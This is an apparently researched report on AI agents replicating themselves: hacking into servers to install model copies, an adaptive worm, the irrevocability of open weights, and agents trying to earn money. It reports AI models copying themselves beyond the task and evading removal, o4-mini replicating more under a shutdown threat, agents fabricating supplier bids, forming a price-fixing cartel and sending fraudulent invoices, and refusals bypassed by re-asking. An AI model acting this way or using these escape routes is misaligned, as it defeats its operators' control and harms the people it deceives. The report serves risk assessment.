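In RepliBench, Black and colleagues scored the skills needed for replication one at a time. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research laboratory, had agents use several of those skills in a single run. Each agent started on a machine that held a model's weights. The researchers told it to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable machine and get the model and its supporting software running there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

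In most runs the two machines were *containers*, isolated environments on one server that each behave like a separate computer. Nobody told the agent what the target's weakness was or helped it once it had started. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying the wording of the instructions, the type of weakness and the software set-up.

### Success rates by model

The table covers runs against the same first target. The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

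| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals | Success rate counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
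| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The newest models succeeded far more often than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs it did not refuse. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs, while GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 12 of 36.

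Air and colleagues also say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded a third of the time. A match would be striking because the Qwen model runs on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, but the samples are small. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4 and from about 22 to 47 percent for the Qwen model. Their tasks also differed. GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model, with 119 gigabytes of weights, and did everything in one session. The Qwen agent installed its own smaller model and handed the copying to a second agent that started with an empty memory.

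The Claude and GPT models rarely failed to break in. Opus 4 got full control of the target in all 36 runs, and GPT-5 in 45 of 47. They then failed to transfer the weights or get the model running. Opus 4.5 started the software that serves the model in 26 runs but got answers from the model in only 6. So Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessors mostly in its skill at installing software, and a developer could hardly withhold that skill without making the model worse at ordinary programming. The larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, failed to break in more often. It got control in 30 of 47 runs, and it started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, in only half of those.

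Counting refusals as failures cuts GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 percent to 15 percent, or 12 of 82 runs. The lower figure is a fair estimate of how often a single request would succeed, but the higher one is a better measure of capability, because a person can reword a refused request and send it again. The larger Qwen model refused 62 percent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 percent against the third. Air and colleagues attribute this variation to the target's name appearing in the instructions. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse. For their own models, OpenAI and Anthropic can also close the account of a customer who keeps asking.

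### Copying weights and copying files

Air and colleagues had the Claude and GPT agents install the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because the agents could not reach their own weights on their developers' servers. The 81 percent for Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at setting up another company's model. The copy would attack the next machine with Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded in only 19 percent of its own runs. Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up, and when that happens depends on how far behind they are.

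An agent running on Claude or GPT could still spread by copying only its files to a new machine and calling the same commercial model from there, so the new machine would not need a GPU. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a small set of text files defines each agent in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, so there is very little to copy. The post predicts that the first self-replicating agents will use one of the leading commercial models and that later ones will switch to open models that they run themselves.

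The provider of a commercial model can cut off agents that use it. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) chose mainly open models for their tests in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. A provider also receives the full text of every request, so it can learn more about what a customer is doing than a server host usually can. But it would still have to distinguish the agents from its other customers, and an agent with accounts at several providers could keep running after losing one.

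An agent that copies its weights to another machine no longer needs a model provider. It needs only hardware, but the machine's owner or host can still switch it off. Air and colleagues write that such a copy has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete, but this is true only of the model.

In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often, and nobody had suggested it. An agent that installs an open-weight model this way does not need the original copy to keep running long enough to send its files.

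### Three steps in 2 hours 41 minutes

Air and colleagues also tested a chain of copies outside containers. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single instruction. The model broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different weakness. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

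The researchers describe launching this chain once and do not say whether earlier attempts failed. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, as in the model's runs against the first target, the chance of completing all three would be (1/3)^3, or about 4 percent. The result shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

For the larger Qwen model, Air and colleagues measured each step separately. After an agent had made a working copy, they saved the state of the new machine and started many runs at the next target from that point. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 9 of 47 runs at the first step, 10 of 114 at the second and 6 of 94 at the third, which is 19, 9 and 6 percent. The chance of three successes in a row is then

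0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 percent. If refusals count as failures, it is about 0.01 percent.

These figures are for one try at each step, but a real agent could try again. If it had ten independent tries per step and nobody stopped it after a failure, its chances of completing each step would rise to 88, 60 and 48 percent, and its chance of completing all three would rise to about one in four.

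How far the copies would spread depends on how many new ones each makes before someone shuts it down. If a copy makes *n* attempts, each with a probability *p* of succeeding, it makes *np* new copies on average, and the population grows only if *np* is greater than 1. That takes 16 attempts at the third step's success rate of 6 in 94. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take as long, a copy making one attempt at a time would need to survive for 8 to 16 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. That would be more than enough time, though a company might notice sooner that someone was using its GPUs.

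The calculation also assumes that there is always another suitable machine to attack. Palisade's public simulator uses the same assumption, and one scenario simulated 13,000 copies from Opus in twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers stress that this is an upper limit. Even as an upper limit, the figure is questionable because it applies Opus's success rate to every copy, but the copies Opus made in the experiment ran on Qwen.

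### What the researchers supplied

Air and colleagues gave the agents their goal, the address of each target and the tools they needed. They equipped the target machines with suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Each target had one easy weakness, lacked the defences a company would normally add, and held login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. For the Qwen models, the instructions also included the command for starting the second agent. The agents found the weaknesses themselves, chose how to transfer the weights and dealt with problems during installation.

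Security specialists outside the project saw little new in the break-ins. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the technologist Antoine Casanova-Mazet called the system "a worm with a planner attached". A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues argue that such large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. A transfer of that size would probably stand out on an ordinary office network, but most machines with suitable GPUs are in places where such transfers are routine.

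Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for replication in the wild is probably finding servers that have GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough for current open-weight models to break into, but they did not test this. They also note that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, although smaller models are becoming more capable and more servers are getting GPUs. An agent with money could avoid the search by renting a GPU, since a single A100 costs one or two dollars an hour. Agents can also break into targets that nobody has weakened for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days in July 2026.

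### Copying with the keys in hand

Open models could copy themselves before 2026 if someone gave them access to the new machine. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published their tests of 32 AI systems in March 2025. They told each system to replicate itself, gave it the credentials for a new container with a GPU, and left it to work out the steps. They also removed some necessary programs from the list of software to install, so the system had to notice what was missing. Each system had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 made at least one working copy.

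The two best systems, built on Qwen2.5-32B and a Mistral model with 123 billion weights, succeeded in 7 of 10 tries. A Qwen model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, also succeeded, though Pan and colleagues give its success rate as 10 percent in one place and 30 percent in another.

Seven in ten is a higher success rate than any of the newer Qwen models achieved in Palisade's experiment, but the Fudan systems did not have to break into a machine, and their own files included scripts for starting the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete few of the subtasks of replication. Pan and colleagues think those tests understated what the models could do. Their own results support this for copying, but show little about whether a system could obtain a machine, because the researchers provided one whenever a system presented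 the right credentials.

### A worm that tries again

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, gave their agents much more time. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm that used an open-weight model from 2025 to work out how to attack each machine it found. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines with common weaknesses, and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

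Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, put the chance of completing a single attack at about 37 percent. The worm did better over a week because its copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed. No defender responded to those failures, so the experiment shows what retries can achieve without interference.

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to combine both kinds of copying. It would install the language model on captured machines with GPUs, while copies on other machines would hold only the agent's software and send their prompts to one of the GPU machines. This removes the need for a commercial provider, which could cut the worm off. It also lets the worm use devices too small to run the model.

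The team argues that shutting down some of the captured machines would not stop the worm, because the remaining copies would send their queries to another machine running the model. That works only while at least one such machine stays online. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the test network counted as GPU machines, so a defender who disconnected those five and the machine that launched the worm would leave the other copies unable to plan.

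The team had too few GPUs to equip every test network, so in the main runs a shared pool maintained by the researchers handled the model queries from every copy of the worm. These runs therefore did not test whether the worm could supply its own compute. In a separate test on machines with GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers had given it ready-made tools for copying itself, because the model made too many errors when it had to write every installation command. The worm therefore received more help with installation than Palisade's agents did, although its targets were more varied and nobody told it which machine to attack next.

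### Copies that nobody asked for

The Palisade, Fudan and Toronto researchers all set out to make a system copy itself, so their main results concern whether systems can do it. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models tend to do it. At the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, they put 21 models in charge of an online service on a *cluster*, a group of machines with software that can start more copies of a service on command. In one scenario, the service was receiving too many requests, and the model had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and the model had to keep it available.

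The instructions did not mention replication. The researchers counted how often each agent started more copies than the task required. They concluded that over half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure.

The agents' behavior was less alarming than it sounds. Starting extra copies is the normal way to handle a sudden load, and these copies stayed on a cluster whose operator could delete them. The Claude and GPT models also ran on outside servers throughout, so none of their weights moved. The second scenario comes closer to evading control, because the agent could succeed only by setting up a separate service that the automatic process was not shrinking. Claude Sonnet 4 never started too many copies in the first scenario but did so in nine of ten trials in the second. Qwen2.5-72B did so in every trial of the first scenario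 and in none of the second. The results depend so much on the task that it is hard to speak of a model's general tendency to replicate.

In a variation on the first scenario, Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Their figures show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating but Claude Sonnet 4 still started copies in all ten trials, although they write that the Claude models obeyed perfectly. OpenAI's o4-mini went from nine trials with copies to two, and then to three when the instructions added that failure would lead to its shutdown. One extra trial out of ten is too little to support their inference that a threat to a model's survival can weaken its obedience.

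An operator who relied on such an instruction would have got very different results depending on the model. A limit on how many copies the cluster will run applies whether or not the model obeys instructions, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to change the limit.

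## Open-weight models and the copies nobody can recall

The Qwen agents in Palisade's experiment could copy their own weights because Alibaba had already published them. Kimi K3 is one of the largest models that a company has released this way. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 but did not publish the weights immediately. While Moonshot could still have withheld them, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could attack computer systems. On 23 July they reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software, or from attacking a simulated company network. Moonshot kept to its schedule, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi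 K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that it published the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July.

Lv describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 License as a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the files. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence for its model V4 Pro. A licence gives a developer some control over companies it can sue, but almost none over anonymous users, and a rogue agent has no legal identity to sue.

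Download counts give only a rough idea of how many copies exist. DEV.co, a software directory, reports 154,000 downloads in 30 days for one compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. One company may download the same files many times, and someone who has downloaded them once can make any number of copies that Hugging Face doesn't count.

### The memory that a copy needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4 percent, for each token, according to Moonshot AI's documentation page, *Kimi K3*. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which most of the weights belong to groups called experts. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the machine must keep all of them readily available.

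Moonshot stores the weights at 4 bits each, which is half a byte, so they take up at least

2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The true figure is slightly higher because compressed formats also store scaling factors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per weight for 4-bit models. The table uses that figure to show how many GPUs would hold the weights of each of three models, excluding the extra memory that a running model needs.

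| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | H100s (80 GB each) | Top gaming cards (32 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,512 GB | 19 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 864 GB | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | 1 | 1 |

Kimi K3 would therefore need three of the eight-GPU H100 machines from the 2024 debate about rogue agents, or one newer machine. Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips for the model, and eight of those chips have a little over 2 terabytes of memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so the chips in one such server cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

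Someone could run Kimi K3 on much cheaper hardware by leaving most of the weights on a drive and reading them as needed. The 104 billion weights used for one token take up about 56 gigabytes. A drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take 5.6 seconds to read them, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour and a half. That might be acceptable to a hobbyist, but it is too slow for an agent that has to take hundreds of actions while a security team looks for it.

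### What the developer gives up

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards when someone gets around them, refuse particular customers and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Moonshot can still do these things on its own platform, but a customer it bans there can run the same model elsewhere.

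A developer can't force an update on existing copies either. DeepSeek has published a revised V4 Pro, labelled 0813, but anyone who prefers the earlier version can keep using it. Deleting the original files wouldn't remove copies that other organisations have published, such as the compressed V4 Pro in DEV.co's figures, which Nvidia made.

A model's refusal training is included in the released weights, but anyone who downloads them can often undo it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without undoing the training, just by asking again a few times.

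Many users want a model that its developer cannot take back. AISI lists dependability as a benefit of open models, because no provider can change or discontinue them. A hospital that builds its records software on an open model can keep using that model even if the developer later decides to withdraw it. For the same reason, the developer could not stop a rogue agent running on the same weights by withdrawing the model.

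### Who can still stop a copy

The power to stop a copy passes to whoever owns the hardware. Nvidia offers Kimi K3 on its own servers and terms of service, and it can suspend a user whether or not Moonshot, the developer, agrees. A host like this can monitor and filter requests just as the developer could, but it may have less reason to, since the public will probably blame the developer if the model does harm. If a customer rents a bare server and installs the model, the host can still switch the machine off but usually doesn't see the requests. If the person running the copy owns the machine, the only outside suppliers are the electricity and internet companies, which have little idea what the machine is doing.

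Few organisations own servers that can run Kimi K3 at a useful speed, and most of them are businesses that a government can find. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a model that only a few organisations can run today will have many more possible hosts in two or three years.

### How far open models trail closed ones

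An irrevocable release would matter much less if open models were years behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. They measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model.

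Their test favours the open models because it ignores any closed model's lead that falls within the margin of error. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Edwards and Emberson add that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

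DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI ran its own tests, including some that were not public, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Skill at attacking computers matters more for replication than a general average. AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in this skill, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for the next version, GLM-5.3, so it is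 too early to say the gap is closing.

In Palisade's experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded about five times as often as Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 came out a month after that experiment and could be near either model, depending on which of AISI's comparisons applies better to replication.

Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. But when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, none of its exploits let it run code of its choice. The leading models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and the testers gave the model initial access. The testers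 concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

### The delay before one gaming card is enough

Kimi K3 needs a data-centre machine, so its release is weak evidence of what a person can run at home. In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), could run models as good as the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about 6 or 7 months on three of their four measures and 12 months on the fourth, which ranks models by whose answers people prefer. Epoch's list of its work on open models, which runs to late October 2026, contains no newer estimate.

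Somala and Emberson started with the card's 29.8 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte). They subtracted 2 for overhead and 6.6 for the *cache*, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. The remaining 21.2 gibibytes can hold about 40 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each.

An agent would probably have to use a smaller model than this. The cache figure assumes 8,000 tokens, and an agent that reads error messages and tracks its earlier steps can easily exceed that. Somala and Emberson put the cache at 15 gibibytes for 20,000 tokens. Subtracting that instead leaves 12.8 gibibytes, enough for about 25 billion weights. Newer designs need less cache, which would raise the limit again.

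They also warn that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in practical work. Still, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from machine to machine in 2026, and its weights would take up only half the memory of such a card if compressed to 4 bits.

### Cheaper to match, more expensive to lead

The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling fast. Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unequally across tasks. Part of such a fall can come from cheaper chips or from hosts accepting smaller profits, so in 2025 Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the part that came from better methods. They looked only at open models, which many competing companies can host, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress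 (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes their result as an efficiency gain of about 3× per year.

A lower price per token does not always make a copy easier to run. AISI estimates that a long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek can charge so little partly because its model uses few of its weights for each token and many customers share the memory that holds them. A single agent with its own copy would have to pay for a machine with all 864 gigabytes of memory and might leave it idle much of the time. The mixture-of-experts design therefore favours large hosts, and an agent that buys from one depends on it as any other customer does.

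The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has also fallen, halving about every eight months according to an Epoch estimate quoted in the same essay. According to Epoch's model data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi K2.5 still scores higher on Epoch's index, at 148 compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

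Even so, training a model like this is far beyond an agent with one rented machine. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a machine with eight of them would need about 57 years to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. If the compute required halves every eight months for four more years, the same machine would then need about 11 months.

Meanwhile, the leading companies keep using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and, more speculatively, 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or nearly 4 times a year. Over a longer period, Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier models grew about 5 times a year. According to Epoch, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for training and running models in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433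 million in all of 2023.

A simple model shows how the two trends combine. Let C be the training compute that a rogue agent or a small group can get, and L the compute that a leading company uses today. Suppose better methods make all training *e* times more efficient each year, and the company also multiplies its compute by *g* each year. After *t* years, the small group can build what would take C × e^t today, and the company can build what would take L × g^t × e^t. The company's advantage is then

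(L × g^t × e^t) / (C × e^t) = (L / C) × g^t.

Better methods multiply both groups' effective compute by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio between them. If the leading group's compute grows fourfold each year (*g* = 4), a group whose compute stays the same falls behind by another factor of 16 in two years. But the smaller group will eventually reach any fixed level of ability, because its effective compute, C × e^t, keeps growing. If the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, a group with a hundredth of what is needed today would have enough in about four and a half years.

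In the model, everyone learns about better methods at once. In practice, companies keep many of theirs secret, which puts the small group further behind. But the group could train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called *distillation*, and catch up for much less money. It would then depend on the owner of the stronger model, who could close the group's account.

### When falling behind matters

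A copy of Kimi K3 that is still running in 2029 will be as capable as it was in 2026, and Moonshot will have no more control over it than it did then. The copy may no longer be able to do what its user wants if the task involves competing with newer systems.

An agent that sells translations will lose income once its customers can get better work at a lower price from a newer model, and it may then be unable to pay its host. An agent that breaks into well-defended computers also has to compete with newer models, because defenders can use them to find and repair flaws first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare, but this only helps on machines whose owners use that time.

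Many harmful tasks need only a fixed level of skill. An old model can write a fraudulent email or break into a server that nobody has updated for years. Sometimes a model only has to be faster than a slow human process. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 analyzed public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The best closed models were some months ahead, but that did not protect users waiting for the update.

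An AI system that must stay at the frontier depends more each year on a small number of companies with very large clusters and on the chipmakers that supply them, which gives outsiders leverage over it. That leverage is shrinking for systems that only have to keep running, because they need less compute and infrastructure each year.

### If companies stop releasing weights

A rogue agent can stay within a few months of the frontier without training a better model itself, by downloading each new open release and switching to it. It would need to pay for a larger server to run the newer models, and it would still depend on developers to keep publishing new weights.

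Developers may stop releasing model weights. Epoch AI lists two strong models from the spring of 2026, Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through their developers' own services. Both companies had released the weights of earlier models. As training costs rise, giving the result away becomes more expensive, and governments may also object to the release of models with dangerous skills. But a company can keep its best model closed and still publish smaller ones. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B in the same generation as the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, and the smaller model is more useful for an agent that has to fit on one GPU.

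Ending the supply of new open-weight models would require all or nearly all of the large developers to stop publishing them. A single company that kept publishing strong models would supply every agent and user, much as one lax host can undo the refusals of the others. If all the developers did stop, open models would fall further behind closed ones each year, and today's lag of a few months could grow to several years. People could still use the copies they had already downloaded and improve them with further training and better supporting software.

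## Agents that earn money and pay for their own servers

A copy of an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer, but the machine it runs on costs money every hour. As long as a person pays that bill, they can stop the copy by no longer paying. If an agent earned more than it cost to run, people could not stop it this way, and it could spend the surplus on more copies. METR's 2024 threat model assumes that agents can do this, but the replication experiments did not test this assumption.

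### Servers that rent more servers

Software can pay its own server rent and start copies of itself without a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes the design of EternalSeedBox, a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server has a Bitcoin wallet, and every twelve hours its software checks how many days of rent it can afford. It extends the lease when less than 30 days remain. If it has enough Bitcoin to spare, it rents another server, installs its own code on it and sends it 40 percent of the remaining Bitcoin. A server within two days of losing its lease sends its Bitcoin to the richest server it can find.

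All these decisions follow fixed rules. Only a number called caution changes from parent to child. It sets how many days of rent a node must have left after starting a copy, which is 60 × (1 + 0.5) = 90 days at the default value of 0.5.

Dogariu and Pouwelse call EternalSeedBox the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire infrastructure through a commercial market, but their results come from a simulation. They ran the real node software with a private Bitcoin network and a simulated version of SporeStack, a company that rents out servers for cryptocurrency.

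The nodes earned nothing from customers. In one run, the researchers gave the first node €10,000. A server costs €98 for 30 days, so the gift paid for about

10,000 / (98 / 30) ≈ 3,060 server-days,

and the fleet could only decide how to divide them up. It grew to 33 nodes within 25 simulated days, and the last node ran out of money on day 153.

In another run, the researchers paid the nodes an artificial income of ten times the rent, but the simulated network dropped so many payments that about half the money never arrived. That fleet reached its eighth generation of copies and mostly had between 40 and 80 nodes. It was still going after 510 simulated days, when the computer running the simulation crashed.

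A real fleet would have to find paying users, a problem that Dogariu and Pouwelse don't solve. They expect the customers to be people whose files other services won't host, because storage on these servers costs about €241 per terabyte a month, roughly ten times the commercial rate.

Two parties could also stop the whole fleet. SporeStack is the only seller the nodes can use, so it could refuse to renew their leases. The operator could stop them faster, because every node checks for new code once a minute and runs whatever the operator has published. Dogariu and Pouwelse want to let users vote on changes instead, which would take that control away from the operator.

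### Shops with an AI manager

Finding customers is harder to reduce to fixed rules, and several companies have tested whether language models can do it. Andon Labs, which studies AI agents by having them run businesses, worked with Anthropic on a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent, Claudius, lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase, newer Claude models, better tools and a set procedure for checking prices and delivery times largely eliminated loss-making weeks.

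Claudius still needed a lot of help. It could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check every purchase with a person. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agent out of bad deals, including a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 law. Anthropic's account does not include the cost of running the models, so the profits may not have covered it. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal also tried the system. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent in their newsroom started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

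In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reported that the company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a credit card. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Andon Labs also has to pay Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of the model over that period.

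Five months is about 3,650 hours, so sales and the model bill each came to roughly $5.50 an hour. Sales just covered the model, with nothing left for goods, wages or rent. The shop would have lost money even if the model had been free. Ordinary mistakes were part of the cause. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale.

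### Online businesses

An online business has no shop rent and no shelves to stack, but agents have not yet made money this way either. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the agents had made no money at all. They had spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on running the models. That is

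2,800 / (7 × 72) ≈ $5.56 per agent-hour,

almost the same as Luna, even though nearly all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the time.

One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked them. It then used the payment company Stripe to send strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices. The email providers had some control over the agent, but it could reach the same people through another service.

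Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents choose their own business ideas and try to make a profit in the real world. It lists 15 businesses run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They have had only three days, which is very little time to build a business. All of them have lost money, $2,742 in total. Ten have sold nothing, and the other five have made 12 sales between them. Translated by Tomorrow, which judging by its name sells translations, has made one sale and lost $104.

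In September 2026, Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform on which other people can set up businesses run by agents. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report on the launch, says that the projects running on it still lose money. According to the French report *Andon Labs lance Pion*, the best models could run an office vending machine at a profit by late 2025, but Andon Labs's shop and café lost money at first because of rent and wages.

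### Better results in simulations

Scores on simulated businesses have risen quickly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that agents start with $500 and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with just over $8,000. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model.

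GPT-6 Astra's gain over the simulated year works out at

(15,515 − 500) / 8,760 ≈ $1.71 an hour.

This would not pay for a model that costs $5.50 an hour. But the comparison may be too harsh. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, says the agents' instructions include a charge for the text they produce. If the simulation deducts that charge from the balance, the $1.71 remains after paying for at least part of the model.

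Some of the gains came from dishonesty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in reaching its $11,182, and Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in a version of the test with competing agents. A real supplier that discovers such tricks can stop dealing with the agent.

Another simulation shows less progress. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which researchers at Princeton had agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with a million dollars. Most of the models went bankrupt, and a simple rule with no AI did better than nearly all of them.

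### Stealing from smart contracts

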